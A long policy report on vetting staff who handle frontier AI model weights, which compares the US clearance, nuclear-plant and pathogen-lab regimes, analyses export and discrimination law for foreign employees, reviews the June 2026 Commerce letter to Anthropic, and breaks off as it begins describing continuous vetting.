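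Staff who will work with classified material on the company's premises also need approved rooms and computers. The rooms are accredited separately from the company's facility clearance, and contractors' representatives reported waits of 12 to 18 months for some secure facilities because of a backlog at a single accrediting organisation. DCSA authorises computer systems faster, in an average of 64 days.

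These steps can add up to years when a company has to complete them one after another. Jeff Spinnanger, a Department of War official, estimated in ISOO's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Transcript* (2026) that it could take 48 months to go from a defined government requirement to work on compartmented intelligence. This was an off-the-cuff estimate for the whole chain of approvals, not a measured average or a typical time for one employee's clearance. Using another organisation's premises can shorten the chain. A pilot programme lets small contractors and universities do classified work on a provider's approved systems, and Spinnanger's department thinks such arrangements could address much of the delay.

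### Other agencies and the United Kingdom

The Energy Department's contractors have had somewhat shorter waits than other contractors. In 2025, monthly averages for the fastest 90 percent of cases included 153 and 187 days at the Top Secret level and figures between 93 and 110 days at the Secret level. The department reported 9,265 initial Top Secret-level decisions for its contractors that year. The number of decisions can vary sharply from month to month, with 679 in November and 1,323 in December.

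The process takes longer for people who apply directly to US intelligence agencies. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* gives an average of 9 to 12 months, and an existing clearance may not shorten it. These times are for agency hires, but a developer whose contract would require its staff to pass similar checks could face similar delays.

In the United Kingdom, staff who need frequent access to the most sensitive government material go through developed vetting, which includes a detailed interview and checks on finances and referees. This queue is separate from DCSA's, so a fall in DCSA's inventory does not shorten the wait for a developer's employees in London. It has also had a backlog. In January 2023, the National Audit Office reported that UK Security Vetting was missing its targets for developed vetting after a rise in demand. A developer planning to use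 the British system should ask its government sponsor for current times, because older averages are as unreliable there as in the United States.

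## Government help without a clearance

A government can check much of what it knows about an applicant by searching its databases, without the interviews that slow a clearance. Federal agencies run these searches on some private employees who never see classified information, including nuclear plant workers and scientists who handle anthrax. The agency then either passes the records to the employer or decides whether the person may have access. In June 2026 the White House raised the possibility of similar help for AI companies.

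### The October 2026 deadline

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, gave four officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. The officials were the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), who was to work through the agency's AI Security Center. The White House said the partnerships could include help with personnel vetting, as well as threat intelligence sharing, joint security exercises and better protection for data centres.

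Vetting help was optional, so the officials could meet the deadline without offering any. The White House made the work subject to existing law and available funding, and gave companies no right they could enforce in court. It did not define vetting help, which could mean anything from advice on interview questions to a search of intelligence files. The FBI, which runs the record checks for nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories, was not among the agencies told to form partnerships.

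The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), listed vetting among the things the voluntary partnerships could offer. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, summarised the same passage as information sharing, joint testing and research, and technical support, but did not mention vetting.

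The deadline fell on October 3. By early December, no agency appeared to have publicly announced a partnership to vet a developer's staff.

On September 29, executives of five AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The terms reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) do not cover staff vetting, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and could use those meetings to agree on a vetting standard. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible future laws.

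On October 4, Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and others, as Geller reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). Later that month the NSA (2026) and other agencies published advice on handling AI-related incidents.

Agencies may also be helping a developer without announcing it. According to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), NSPM-11 called for a classified annex, and an NSA official did not identify the companies in a separate programme for testing models. Developers also have informal contacts. Constantin notes that Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on OpenAI's board, and that Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice a deputy director of the CIA. Former officials may be able to arrange a briefing, but they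 can't give a company access to federal records.

### Nuclear power plants

At a nuclear plant, as at a frontier developer, a private company often owns the dangerous asset, employs the staff and decides whom to let near it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US plants, requires operators to vet anyone who will enter a plant's protected areas without an escort. Under its rule 10 CFR 73.56, operators must have "high assurance" that these people are trustworthy and reliable.

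With the applicant's consent, the operator verifies their identity, reviews three years of employment and examines their credit history. It also speaks to references, including people the applicant did not suggest. The applicant takes a psychological assessment, and a clinician interviews them if the results raise concerns.

A separate rule, 10 CFR 73.57, gives the operator an FBI criminal record check, which a frontier developer can't get. The operator sends the applicant's fingerprints to the NRC, which forwards them to the FBI. The operator then receives any criminal record. Congress authorised these checks in 1986 by adding section 149 to the Atomic Energy Act. The FBI gives no opinion on the applicant. An official at the plant considers the record along with the other information about the applicant and makes the decision.

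The NRC limits how operators can use these records. Operators can't refuse someone solely because of an arrest that ended in acquittal, or one more than a year old whose outcome is unknown. They also can't use the records to discriminate by race, religion or national origin, or to infringe the person's free-speech rights. Before refusing someone because of the FBI record, an operator must show them the record and allow at least ten days to begin a challenge.

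Operators share vetting information, so a contractor who moves from one plant to another can often avoid repeating the whole process. The shared information also includes refusals. If AI companies copied this system, they could hire each other's vetted staff faster, but one company's mistake could damage an engineer's prospects at all of them.

A fingerprint check does not detect beliefs that change after a person is hired, as Sharif Mobley's may have. Mobley, an American from New Jersey, worked as a labourer at several nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 after passing the checks then in force. In 2010 Yemen arrested him as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. Officials reported no evidence that he had harmed a plant.

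### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on who could work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, the FBI assesses each person who needs access, including staff at universities and private companies. The applicant submits fingerprints and a short form, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration, national security and other federal databases.

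Some findings bar a person automatically, including unlawful drug use, commitment to a mental institution, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces and a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The law also bars nationals of countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, which does not include China, unless they are permanent residents.

The FBI also reports whether any federal law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the applicant of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation or of being an agent of a foreign power, even if the suspicion has not led to a charge. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture then grants or refuses access.

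Frontier developers most need the search for foreign agents, because a company can't learn from court files or a credit report that an applicant is a suspected agent. If US counterintelligence officers already suspected an applicant, they could keep that person away from model weights without revealing their evidence to the company. But a refusal might alert the suspect, and investigators sometimes prefer to watch a suspected spy. A law for AI companies would need to set out who decides when protecting the weights conflicts with watching the suspect.

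The best-known failure involves Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who, the FBI concluded, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI checks began after the letters were sent, but Ivins then continued to work with anthrax for years despite a long psychiatric history. The FBI looked for a formal commitment or court finding, so psychiatric treatment alone would not have disqualified him.

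In 2012 the government began requiring laboratories to assess the suitability of staff who work with the most dangerous biological agents, both before and after granting them access. Employers still needed to know their own staff, even with a federal database check.

The two systems differ mainly in what the employer learns and who makes the decision. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| | Nuclear power plants | Dangerous pathogens |
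|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act, section 149; 10 CFR 73.56 and 73.57 | Bioterrorism Act of 2002; 42 CFR part 73 and matching farm rules |
| Federal records searched | Criminal | Criminal, immigration, national security and others |
| What the employer receives | The criminal record | An approval or refusal |
| Who decides | The plant operator | The CDC or the Department of Agriculture |
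| Usual time | Days for the FBI result, a few weeks in all | One to two months |
| Repeat checks | Criminal and credit history every three or five years | Every three years |
| Appeal | Impartial review inside the company, sometimes outside arbitration | Written appeal within 180 days, then a court |

Outside arbitration is an option at nuclear plants because a federal appeals court ruled in *Exelon Generation v. Local 15* (2012) that the NRC's rules did not prevent unionised workers from taking a refusal of access to an arbitrator.

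### Why a developer needs a statute

Federal law lets the FBI share its criminal records mainly with government bodies. Congress has made exceptions for particular private industries, such as banking and nuclear power, but not for AI developers. A president can tell agencies to cooperate with companies, but a memorandum can't override the limits Congress has set on these records.

An applicant's signed waiver can remove a privacy objection to releasing a record, but it doesn't authorise the FBI to run a search for a private company. Applicants can order a copy of their own FBI record, and a developer might ask to see it. Asking would be legally risky in California, because the record may list arrests that employers there can't consider. The record would also contain nothing from intelligence files.

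A state could arrange for the FBI to check the fingerprints of some staff at AI developers. Under a 1972 federal law, the FBI can do this for a state that has passed a suitable statute requiring the checks for a specific occupation. California could pass one for people who handle the weights of frontier models. The results would have to go to a government agency, so the state would need an office to receive them and decide who was fit for the job. The state still couldn't order a search of federal intelligence databases.

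Under existing law, agencies can explain how foreign recruiters approach AI researchers, advise a company on its screening process and, in some cases, warn it about a specific threat. They can also vet people who regularly enter federal buildings or use federal computer systems, even if those people never see classified information. A 2004 presidential directive, HSPD-12, requires background checks for such contractors.

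The government could check some of a developer's engineers if they worked on a model at a federal site. Nevo proposes government-owned data centres, run in partnership with companies, that only vetted people could enter. These sites would give the government a clear basis for vetting, but Nevo estimates that building them would cost tens of billions of dollars. Changing the law on record checks would be much cheaper. Using the sites would also require companies to move their most valuable models into facilities they didn't own.

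### Two designs for AI companies

The government partnership in the SL5 Task Force's revised screening rule would rely on existing powers, which mostly cover government jobs, classified information and federal sites. These powers usually don't cover a developer's own offices or commercial weights, so the partnership would probably need a new law.

Under the partnership, repeat investigations would follow the government's schedule instead of the Task Force's more frequent one. If every applicant also needed a full investigation, the partnership would add to the queue at DCSA.

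The Task Force also points to a less demanding option, as it thinks its private SenL scheme "would benefit greatly from government information-sharing". A developer could interview the applicant and check their work history while an agency searched federal databases. The agency would answer within weeks, and the developer would still decide whether to hire the applicant. This would combine useful parts of both older systems and put less strain on DCSA's investigators.

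Nevo's proposal would have government do more of the work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, would work with DCSA to develop screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. Nevo wants the process to balance security with the need to hire quickly, and cites the NRC as a precedent for the changes in employment law that the screening might require.

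The NRC example supports Nevo by showing that Congress can require private companies to vet staff and can give those companies federal records for the purpose. But the NRC also licenses each plant, inspects its vetting and can fine an operator that breaks the rules. Pathogen laboratories also have to register with the government. No agency has comparable authority over frontier developers, so CISA could write a good screening process and still be unable to make a company follow it. CISA was also missing from the AI task force announced in October, according to Geller.

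Congress could create a narrower form of oversight, in which a developer that wanted federal checks would register the jobs and systems it needed to protect and agree to audits of how it used the results. The developer would not need the government's permission to train or release a model. This would protect applicants against misuse of their records, but companies could choose not to register. If Congress wanted every frontier developer to vet the staff who handle its model weights, it would have to make registration compulsory.

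### What Congress has considered

Congress has begun to address insider threats at AI companies, mostly by telling agencies to write guidance or contract requirements. In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, it told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering insider threats among other risks. The Pentagon can apply such requirements to its suppliers through contracts, so a developer with a defence contract might have to vet more of its staff. However, the section does not give developers access to FBI records.

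ClearanceJobs describes a provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act for an "AI Security Playbook", which would cover insider threats, clearance decisions and the protection of model weights. The Director of National Intelligence would consult AI developers and other agencies. The playbook could help companies agree on which jobs need the closest checks, but guidance alone would not authorise an agency to search its databases on the companies' behalf.

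Other proposals focus on the models. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing. The Service does not describe a staff-vetting scheme in either. It also notes that Congress may oversee the security work under NSPM-11, so a committee could ask the four officials what vetting help they have offered and on what legal basis.

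To give developers the same help that nuclear plants receive, Congress would have to define the jobs covered, choose which databases to search and specify whether the company or an agency makes the final decision. It should also be careful about copying the pathogen law's list of automatic bars, which could exclude an engineer who uses cannabis legally in California.

### Secret findings and the right to reply

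Suppose an agency searches its files on an engineer and tells the developer not to give her access to model weights. If the agency explains why, it might expose an informant or reveal that it has intercepted someone's messages. It could send only its recommendation, as Just Security suggests. This would also protect the engineer's privacy, since her employer wouldn't receive unproven allegations about her.

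But a recommendation without reasons gives the company no way to judge whether the agency is right or has, for example, confused the engineer with someone else. In practice, few companies would ignore a government warning about someone who could copy their most valuable model, so the engineer needs a way to challenge the recommendation.

The nuclear system can be fairly open because the FBI record usually concerns events that the applicant already knows about. The pathogen law also has to deal with secret evidence. On appeal, the government can consider information that the applicant doesn't see, and a court can examine sensitive documents without her present. If the judge decides that the applicant should have a chance to respond, the government can remove sensitive details from the documents or give her a summary.

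A law for AI staff could adopt that procedure and improve on it. When a refusal is based on ordinary records, such as a conviction, the engineer should see them before the decision becomes final. When it is based on intelligence, she should receive a summary, and a reviewer outside the agency should see the full evidence. A lawyer with a security clearance could challenge the secret evidence on her behalf. The company could move her to other work during the appeal, which would protect the weights without ending her employment.

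Congress should also prohibit refusals based on lawful political activity, as the NRC does for the use of criminal records. The suspension of clearances at SentinelOne after President Trump's dispute with Chris Krebs shows why a promise of restraint would not be enough. Without a ban, an administration could use secret recommendations to remove critics from AI companies, and the companies might never learn the real reason.

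Some evidence could not be summarised safely. If only one person knew about a meeting between the engineer and a foreign official, even mentioning the meeting could identify the source. The agency would then have to withdraw its objection or ask the reviewer to decide on evidence that the engineer could not answer herself. Relying on such evidence may be acceptable for a few dozen people who can copy a frontier model's weights, especially if they can keep working elsewhere in the company. It would be much harder to justify for thousands of researchers whose access is less dangerous.

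## Foreign nationals on the staff

Many people who build frontier models are not US citizens. A developer that vets them has to follow rules that depend on their citizenship or immigration status, whether or not anyone has a reason to distrust them. Some of these rules restrict what foreign staff may see, and others stop the company from refusing to hire them.

### Counting the foreign staff

Company figures on foreign staff are mostly not public. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* described many of Anthropic's employees as foreign nationals and noted that foreigners work on these models at all the major developers. The published estimates cover AI researchers in general and mix groups that the law treats differently. A foreign-born researcher may have been a US citizen for decades, and a foreign-educated one may be an American who studied abroad. Limits on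 clearances apply only to non-citizens, and export law restricts only some of them.

The most detailed estimate for leading researchers comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It combined three lists of AI researchers in the United States, based on papers from 2010 to 2021: the 100 most published, the 100 most cited, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers someone has written. The lists contained 217 different people. About 70 percent were foreign-born or foreign-educated, including 50 from China and 14 from India. But most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, and about 74 percent had held university posts while publishing, so they are a poor sample of the staff at a company like Anthropic, which is five years old.

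Newer counts group researchers by where they took their first degree. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that among researchers at US institutions who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019, 27 percent had a first degree from China and 31 percent had one from the United States. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute study showing that by 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at US organisations had graduated from Chinese universities.

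The country where someone earned a first degree is an unreliable guide to citizenship. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. Wang grew up in China and finished high school in Nanjing, but counts as American talent because of a first degree from Berkeley. The opposite error is also common, because many graduates of Chinese universities have become US citizens.

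Developers could easily publish better figures. Every new employee in the United States declares on a federal form, the I-9, whether they are a citizen, a permanent resident or otherwise authorized to work. A company could add up those answers without asking staff anything new.

### Clearances and the exception for non-citizens

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance. Naturalised citizens are as eligible as citizens by birth, although adjudicators will look at their ties abroad.

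Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, allows a narrow exception. An agency can grant a non-citizen a Limited Access Authorization for a specific project or contract if it has a compelling reason to use that person's special expertise. The authorization goes no higher than Secret and excludes any information that the US government would not release to the person's own country. Investigators must also be able to examine the past ten years of the person's life. A British chip designer might meet these conditions, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly would not, because the government releases practically no classified information to China.

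The United Kingdom puts more weight on residence. Applicants for developed vetting normally need to have lived in the country for about ten years, but many posts do not require British citizenship. A French researcher at a developer's London office could therefore qualify for British vetting but be unable to get an American clearance.

### Deemed exports

Export law can restrict foreign staff even when none of their work is classified. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the Commerce Department treats the release as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", according to the regulation quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* An engineer who gave up Chinese citizenship and is now a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

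The State Department applies a stricter test under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology. It counts every citizenship a foreign person has ever held, so the same engineer would still count as Chinese. Neither set of rules treats permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum as foreign persons.

Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology and the employee's country. Most work at an AI developer needs none. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule that would have put some model weights on the Commerce Department's control list. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, so handling weights does not automatically require a licence. A model's answers might require one, however, if they contain the information needed to make a controlled product, such as certain chemical equipment. Just Security warns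 that this risk is greatest for staff who use powerful unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities.

Before many foreign engineers start work, their employer must also certify whether it needs an export licence to give them access to its technology. This certification is part of the petition for certain work visas, including the common H-1B.

### Discrimination law

Federal law usually forbids a company from hiring only citizens. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, an employer with at least four employees cannot refuse to hire citizens, refugees, people with asylum or most permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Permanent residents can lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. An employer may prefer a citizen over a non-citizen only if the two are equally qualified.

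The statute has an exception for jobs in which a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. A developer can use this exception for a classified contract, but not on the grounds that its own security policy, or a private standard like the SL5 Task Force's, reserves the top tier for citizens.

Visa holders do not have this protection against citizenship discrimination, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects them against national-origin discrimination at employers with 15 or more staff. A developer can refuse to sponsor any visas, but it takes a serious legal risk if it sponsors Canadians and rejects Chinese applicants for the same work without a reason in export law. Title VII has its own national-security exception, which applies when a statute or executive order sets up a security programme for the job and the applicant has not met its requirements.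 Some courts also read another civil rights statute, 42 U.S.C. 1981, as barring private employers from discriminating against non-citizens.

| Status | Security clearance | Deemed-export licence | Protection under 8 U.S.C. 1324b against citizenship discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Eligible | Never needed | Yes |
| Permanent resident | Limited Access Authorization at most | Never needed | Usually |
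| Refugee or person with asylum | Limited Access Authorization at most | Never needed | Yes |
| Visa holder | Limited Access Authorization at most | Sometimes needed | No |

Companies have strong reasons to exclude non-citizens when in doubt. A deliberate export violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, while the civil penalty for a first offence under 1324b is usually a few thousand dollars for each person affected. A cautious compliance officer may well prefer to consider only citizens.

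In an April 2023 fact sheet, the Justice Department told employers that export rules do not require or authorise them to limit jobs to US citizens. It also advised them to keep export checks separate from the I-9 check of a person's right to work. General Motors had combined the two and demanded unexpired foreign passports from newly hired permanent residents. It had no reason to ask for them under export law, which does not class permanent residents as foreign persons. The company agreed in April 2023 to pay $365,000 in civil penalties.

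The department has not enforced the rule consistently. In August 2023 it sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and had wrongly cited export law as the reason. The department dropped the case in February 2025 without a ruling on the merits. Rejected applicants can still bring their own complaints, so the dropped case does not protect a developer from liability.

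### The Commerce Department's letter of June 12

The government showed in June 2026 how quickly export law could cut off foreign staff from a company's models. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Its main instruction, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before any export of either model, including a deemed export, to any destination or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

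Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The company had released Fable days earlier, after agencies in the same department tested the model and approved the launch.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's foreign national employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not separate users by nationality at such short notice. DW reported that the *New York Times* had called the order "unusually expansive", since it could also stop Anthropic's staff in allied countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom from using the models. Permanent residents should have been unaffected, because the legal definition of a foreign person excludes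 them.

None of the reported reasons for the order concerned the conduct of Anthropic's foreign staff. Amazon researchers had found a possible way around Fable's safeguards that could expose software vulnerabilities. According to a copy of the letter described in the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the warning. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. The government was trying to stop outside users from misusing the models, and Anthropic's foreign engineers lost access because the order covered every foreign person.

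The restrictions ended in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. The licence requirement had applied to Anthropic's foreign staff for 14 days on Mythos 5 and 18 days on Fable 5.

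Two or three weeks is a long interruption for a security team whose foreign members cannot examine the model they are supposed to protect, even if it is a short one for the company. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the ban on foreign nationals, arguing that the ban could help US adversaries.

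### Was access an export?

The department's legal argument was new. The department had previously said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the department's website. The law firm also points to a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

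The Harvard Law Review essay considers it a considerable stretch to call a customer's exchange of prompts and replies a release of the model's technology. It concludes that letting an engineer work directly with the weights probably is a release, because the engineer has access to the technology itself. Even if a court rejected the department's theory for customers, the government could have a much stronger case for applying it to foreign staff who handle weights or source code.

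A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the episode as part of a shift towards ad hoc government control. A developer cannot plan its staffing around a rule that can be issued on a Friday evening and end within the same month.

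Before the June letter, administration officials had considered barring foreign employees at all US developers from accessing frontier models, but industry opposition kept the idea out of the June 2 executive order, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security relays. The letter revived fear of a wider ban, as the headline of The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* indicates. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026).

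### A technology control plan for an AI company

Defence contractors and chipmakers have employed foreign engineers under deemed-export rules for decades. They use technology control plans, which set out in writing who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, propose adapting these plans for frontier developers.

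Under one proposal, the depth of vetting would depend on an employee's access. Most employees would need only a check of their status under export law and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, would undergo a deeper review. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would undergo the most rigorous review, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from the 13 clearance guidelines.

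The deeper review would cover "substantive contacts", a term from section 126.18 of the ITAR. Reviewers look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests the person might divert technology. Under section 126.18, nationality alone does not prohibit access. But the section mainly governs employees of approved foreign companies, so a US developer can use its criteria but cannot rely on it to avoid needing a licence.

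Almost everyone who grew up in China has relatives or friends there, so a reviewer who treated weekly calls home as a warning sign would in effect flag people for their origin. A better reviewer would ask what the relatives do, whether anyone has asked the employee about work, and whether the employee disclosed the contact. Asking US citizens the same questions makes a discrimination claim less likely and also improves security, since US citizens sometimes spy for other countries, as Ana Montes did for Cuba.

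Logging also has to change. An aerospace company can record who opened a controlled drawing, but an internal AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want developers to log what employees ask internal models and what the models return. These logs would help a company find violations and report them to the government. They would also contain the most sensitive answers, so the company would have to control who reads them, and a foreign person who reviewed them might need a licence too.

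Some cases would still go to the government for a licence. Each application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials assess for the risk of diversion. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until the licence arrives. Export rules allow some releases to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the ITAR, government policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, so Khawam and Schnabel would keep them out of work designed to draw weapons information from a model.

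The number of licence applications depends on how many foreign staff have jobs that involve controlled technology. A developer with 600 foreign persons on its US staff would have to file 600 applications if all of them needed a licence to use its best model, but only 30 if one in 20 had a job that involved controlled technology. Other industries have used these plans for a long time, which shows that companies can run them but not how many thefts they have prevented. Unlike a manufacturer with a fixed set of drawings, an AI developer would also have to predict what a model might answer.

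### Should developers exclude more people?

Supporters of stricter rules worry most that staff with relatives in China could be coerced, because the law there requires citizens to support state intelligence work. They can also point out that a ban on certain nationalities would take effect at once, without waiting for background investigations.

In June 2026, Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee made a similar argument about US national laboratories, citing China's National Intelligence Law and more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025 (IANS, 2026, *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny*). They have introduced a bill, the GATE Act, to limit access. In October, Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger AI safeguards, included visa restrictions in its policy platform (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls,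 visa restrictions*).

The number of visits measures how many people had an opportunity to steal, not how many did. There is no public count of thefts by AI company staff broken down by citizenship, so nobody can tell from the data how much risk a ban on foreign nationals would remove. A ban would also miss naturalised citizens with the same family ties abroad, and Americans recruited by a foreign service.

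Opponents reply that excluded researchers will work for someone else. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) describes the competition for AI talent as largely zero-sum, so each Chinese-born researcher who comes to the United States is one fewer for China. The Federation of American Scientists argues that when the government denies a researcher a grant on security grounds, that person may conclude that the idea has value and seek money elsewhere, and an unscrupulous few might approach a hostile government.

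The best evidence on where researchers go comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, who traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had left for China and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies. Most of the researchers stayed despite the moderate pressure of visa delays and the China Initiative prosecutions. A ban on access to frontier models would be much harsher, and none of the 100 had faced one by the end of the study.

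Even a small outflow can matter. One of the ten who left, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. Many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models. Advocates of exclusion may see him as a competitor trained by an American university, and opponents as the kind of researcher the United States should try harder to keep. A ban on access to company weights would not have kept him from becoming a competitor, because he learned the field at a university.

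New arrivals may be more sensitive to policy than established researchers. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70 percent of AI researchers with first degrees from China were still there in 2025, a much larger share than in 2019. American hostility may be one reason, but Chinese companies and universities have also improved, and people who would once have had to move abroad can now do leading research at home. These figures cannot show how much each factor contributed.

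On this evidence, a ban on foreign staff across whole companies would deprive them of a great deal of talent for an unknown gain in security. The case for exclusion is stronger for the few people who can copy the weights. A company can fill those few dozen jobs without Chinese citizens and lose little research ability, and these are also the jobs in which a coerced employee could do the most damage. But a developer cannot lawfully exclude permanent residents from them on its own. Congress or a federal agency would have to require it, and could then decide whether to bar the whole group or let individuals show that their foreign ties pose little risk.

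### Two engineers with the same passport

Suppose two Chinese citizens, Mei and Jun, apply to a San Francisco developer for the same job, which involves testing whether an unreleased model can help with cyberattacks. Mei is a permanent resident, and Jun would need an H-1B visa.

The company asks Mei and Jun whether they are US citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. Mei can answer yes, and the company needs nothing more from her for export purposes, so it should not ask for her Chinese passport. Jun answers no, and the company asks which citizenships and foreign permanent residence he holds. It cannot reject Mei for not being a citizen. If it rejected Jun because the job needed a licence that would take months, it would have a plausible defence, but a weaker one if it had never checked whether the job needed a licence.

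Jun and Mei both accept offers. The company's lawyers conclude that the model could produce cyber technology that needs an export licence for China, so Jun works on public models while the government considers his application. Export law lets Mei start testing at once.

The company then reviews both engineers' foreign contacts. Jun speaks to his parents every week and has no other ties to China. Mei has an unpaid visiting post at a university in Harbin that works closely with the Chinese military. Although she disclosed the post, it is the more serious concern, and the company keeps her off the unreleased model until she gives it up. Mei needs no export licence, so a check of export status alone would have restricted Jun and missed the concern about her.

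Even after Jun had his licence, if another letter like Lutnick's created a requirement that the licence did not cover, he would lose access to the model within hours, while Mei could carry on working.

If the developer moved the tests to a classified contract, Mei and Jun would both have to leave the project. Mei could usually apply for citizenship after five years as a permanent resident and, once naturalized, would be eligible for a clearance. Jun would first need permanent residence, which Chinese applicants often wait years for because of annual limits for each country.

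## Checks and monitoring after hire

Mei disclosed her visiting post in Harbin because the company asked about foreign ties before giving her access. If she had accepted the post a year later, no check on applicants could have found it. An approval reflects a person's circumstances on the day of the decision and becomes less reliable as they change.

An employee's finances may change after hire because of a divorce, gambling or a large tax bill on company shares that they can't yet sell. A researcher who loses an argument over releasing a model may come to see the company's leaders as reckless. Joining a frontier developer also makes someone more interesting to foreign intelligence services, which can often learn where a person works from a public profile. An engineer whom the company screened for ordinary office systems may have access to model weights three years later.

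### How government continuous vetting works

The US government used to repeat its investigations, generally every five years for a Top Secret clearance and every ten for a Secret one. Continuous vetting has largely replaced those reinvestigations. The rules for agencies are in ODNI and OPM's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*. ODNI is the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who sets vetting policy for the most sensitive jobs. In outline, the process has seven steps:

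1. **Enrolment.** After approving someone, the agency with primary responsibility for that person enrols them and records this in a government-wide database. Any other agency they work for must not enrol them again.
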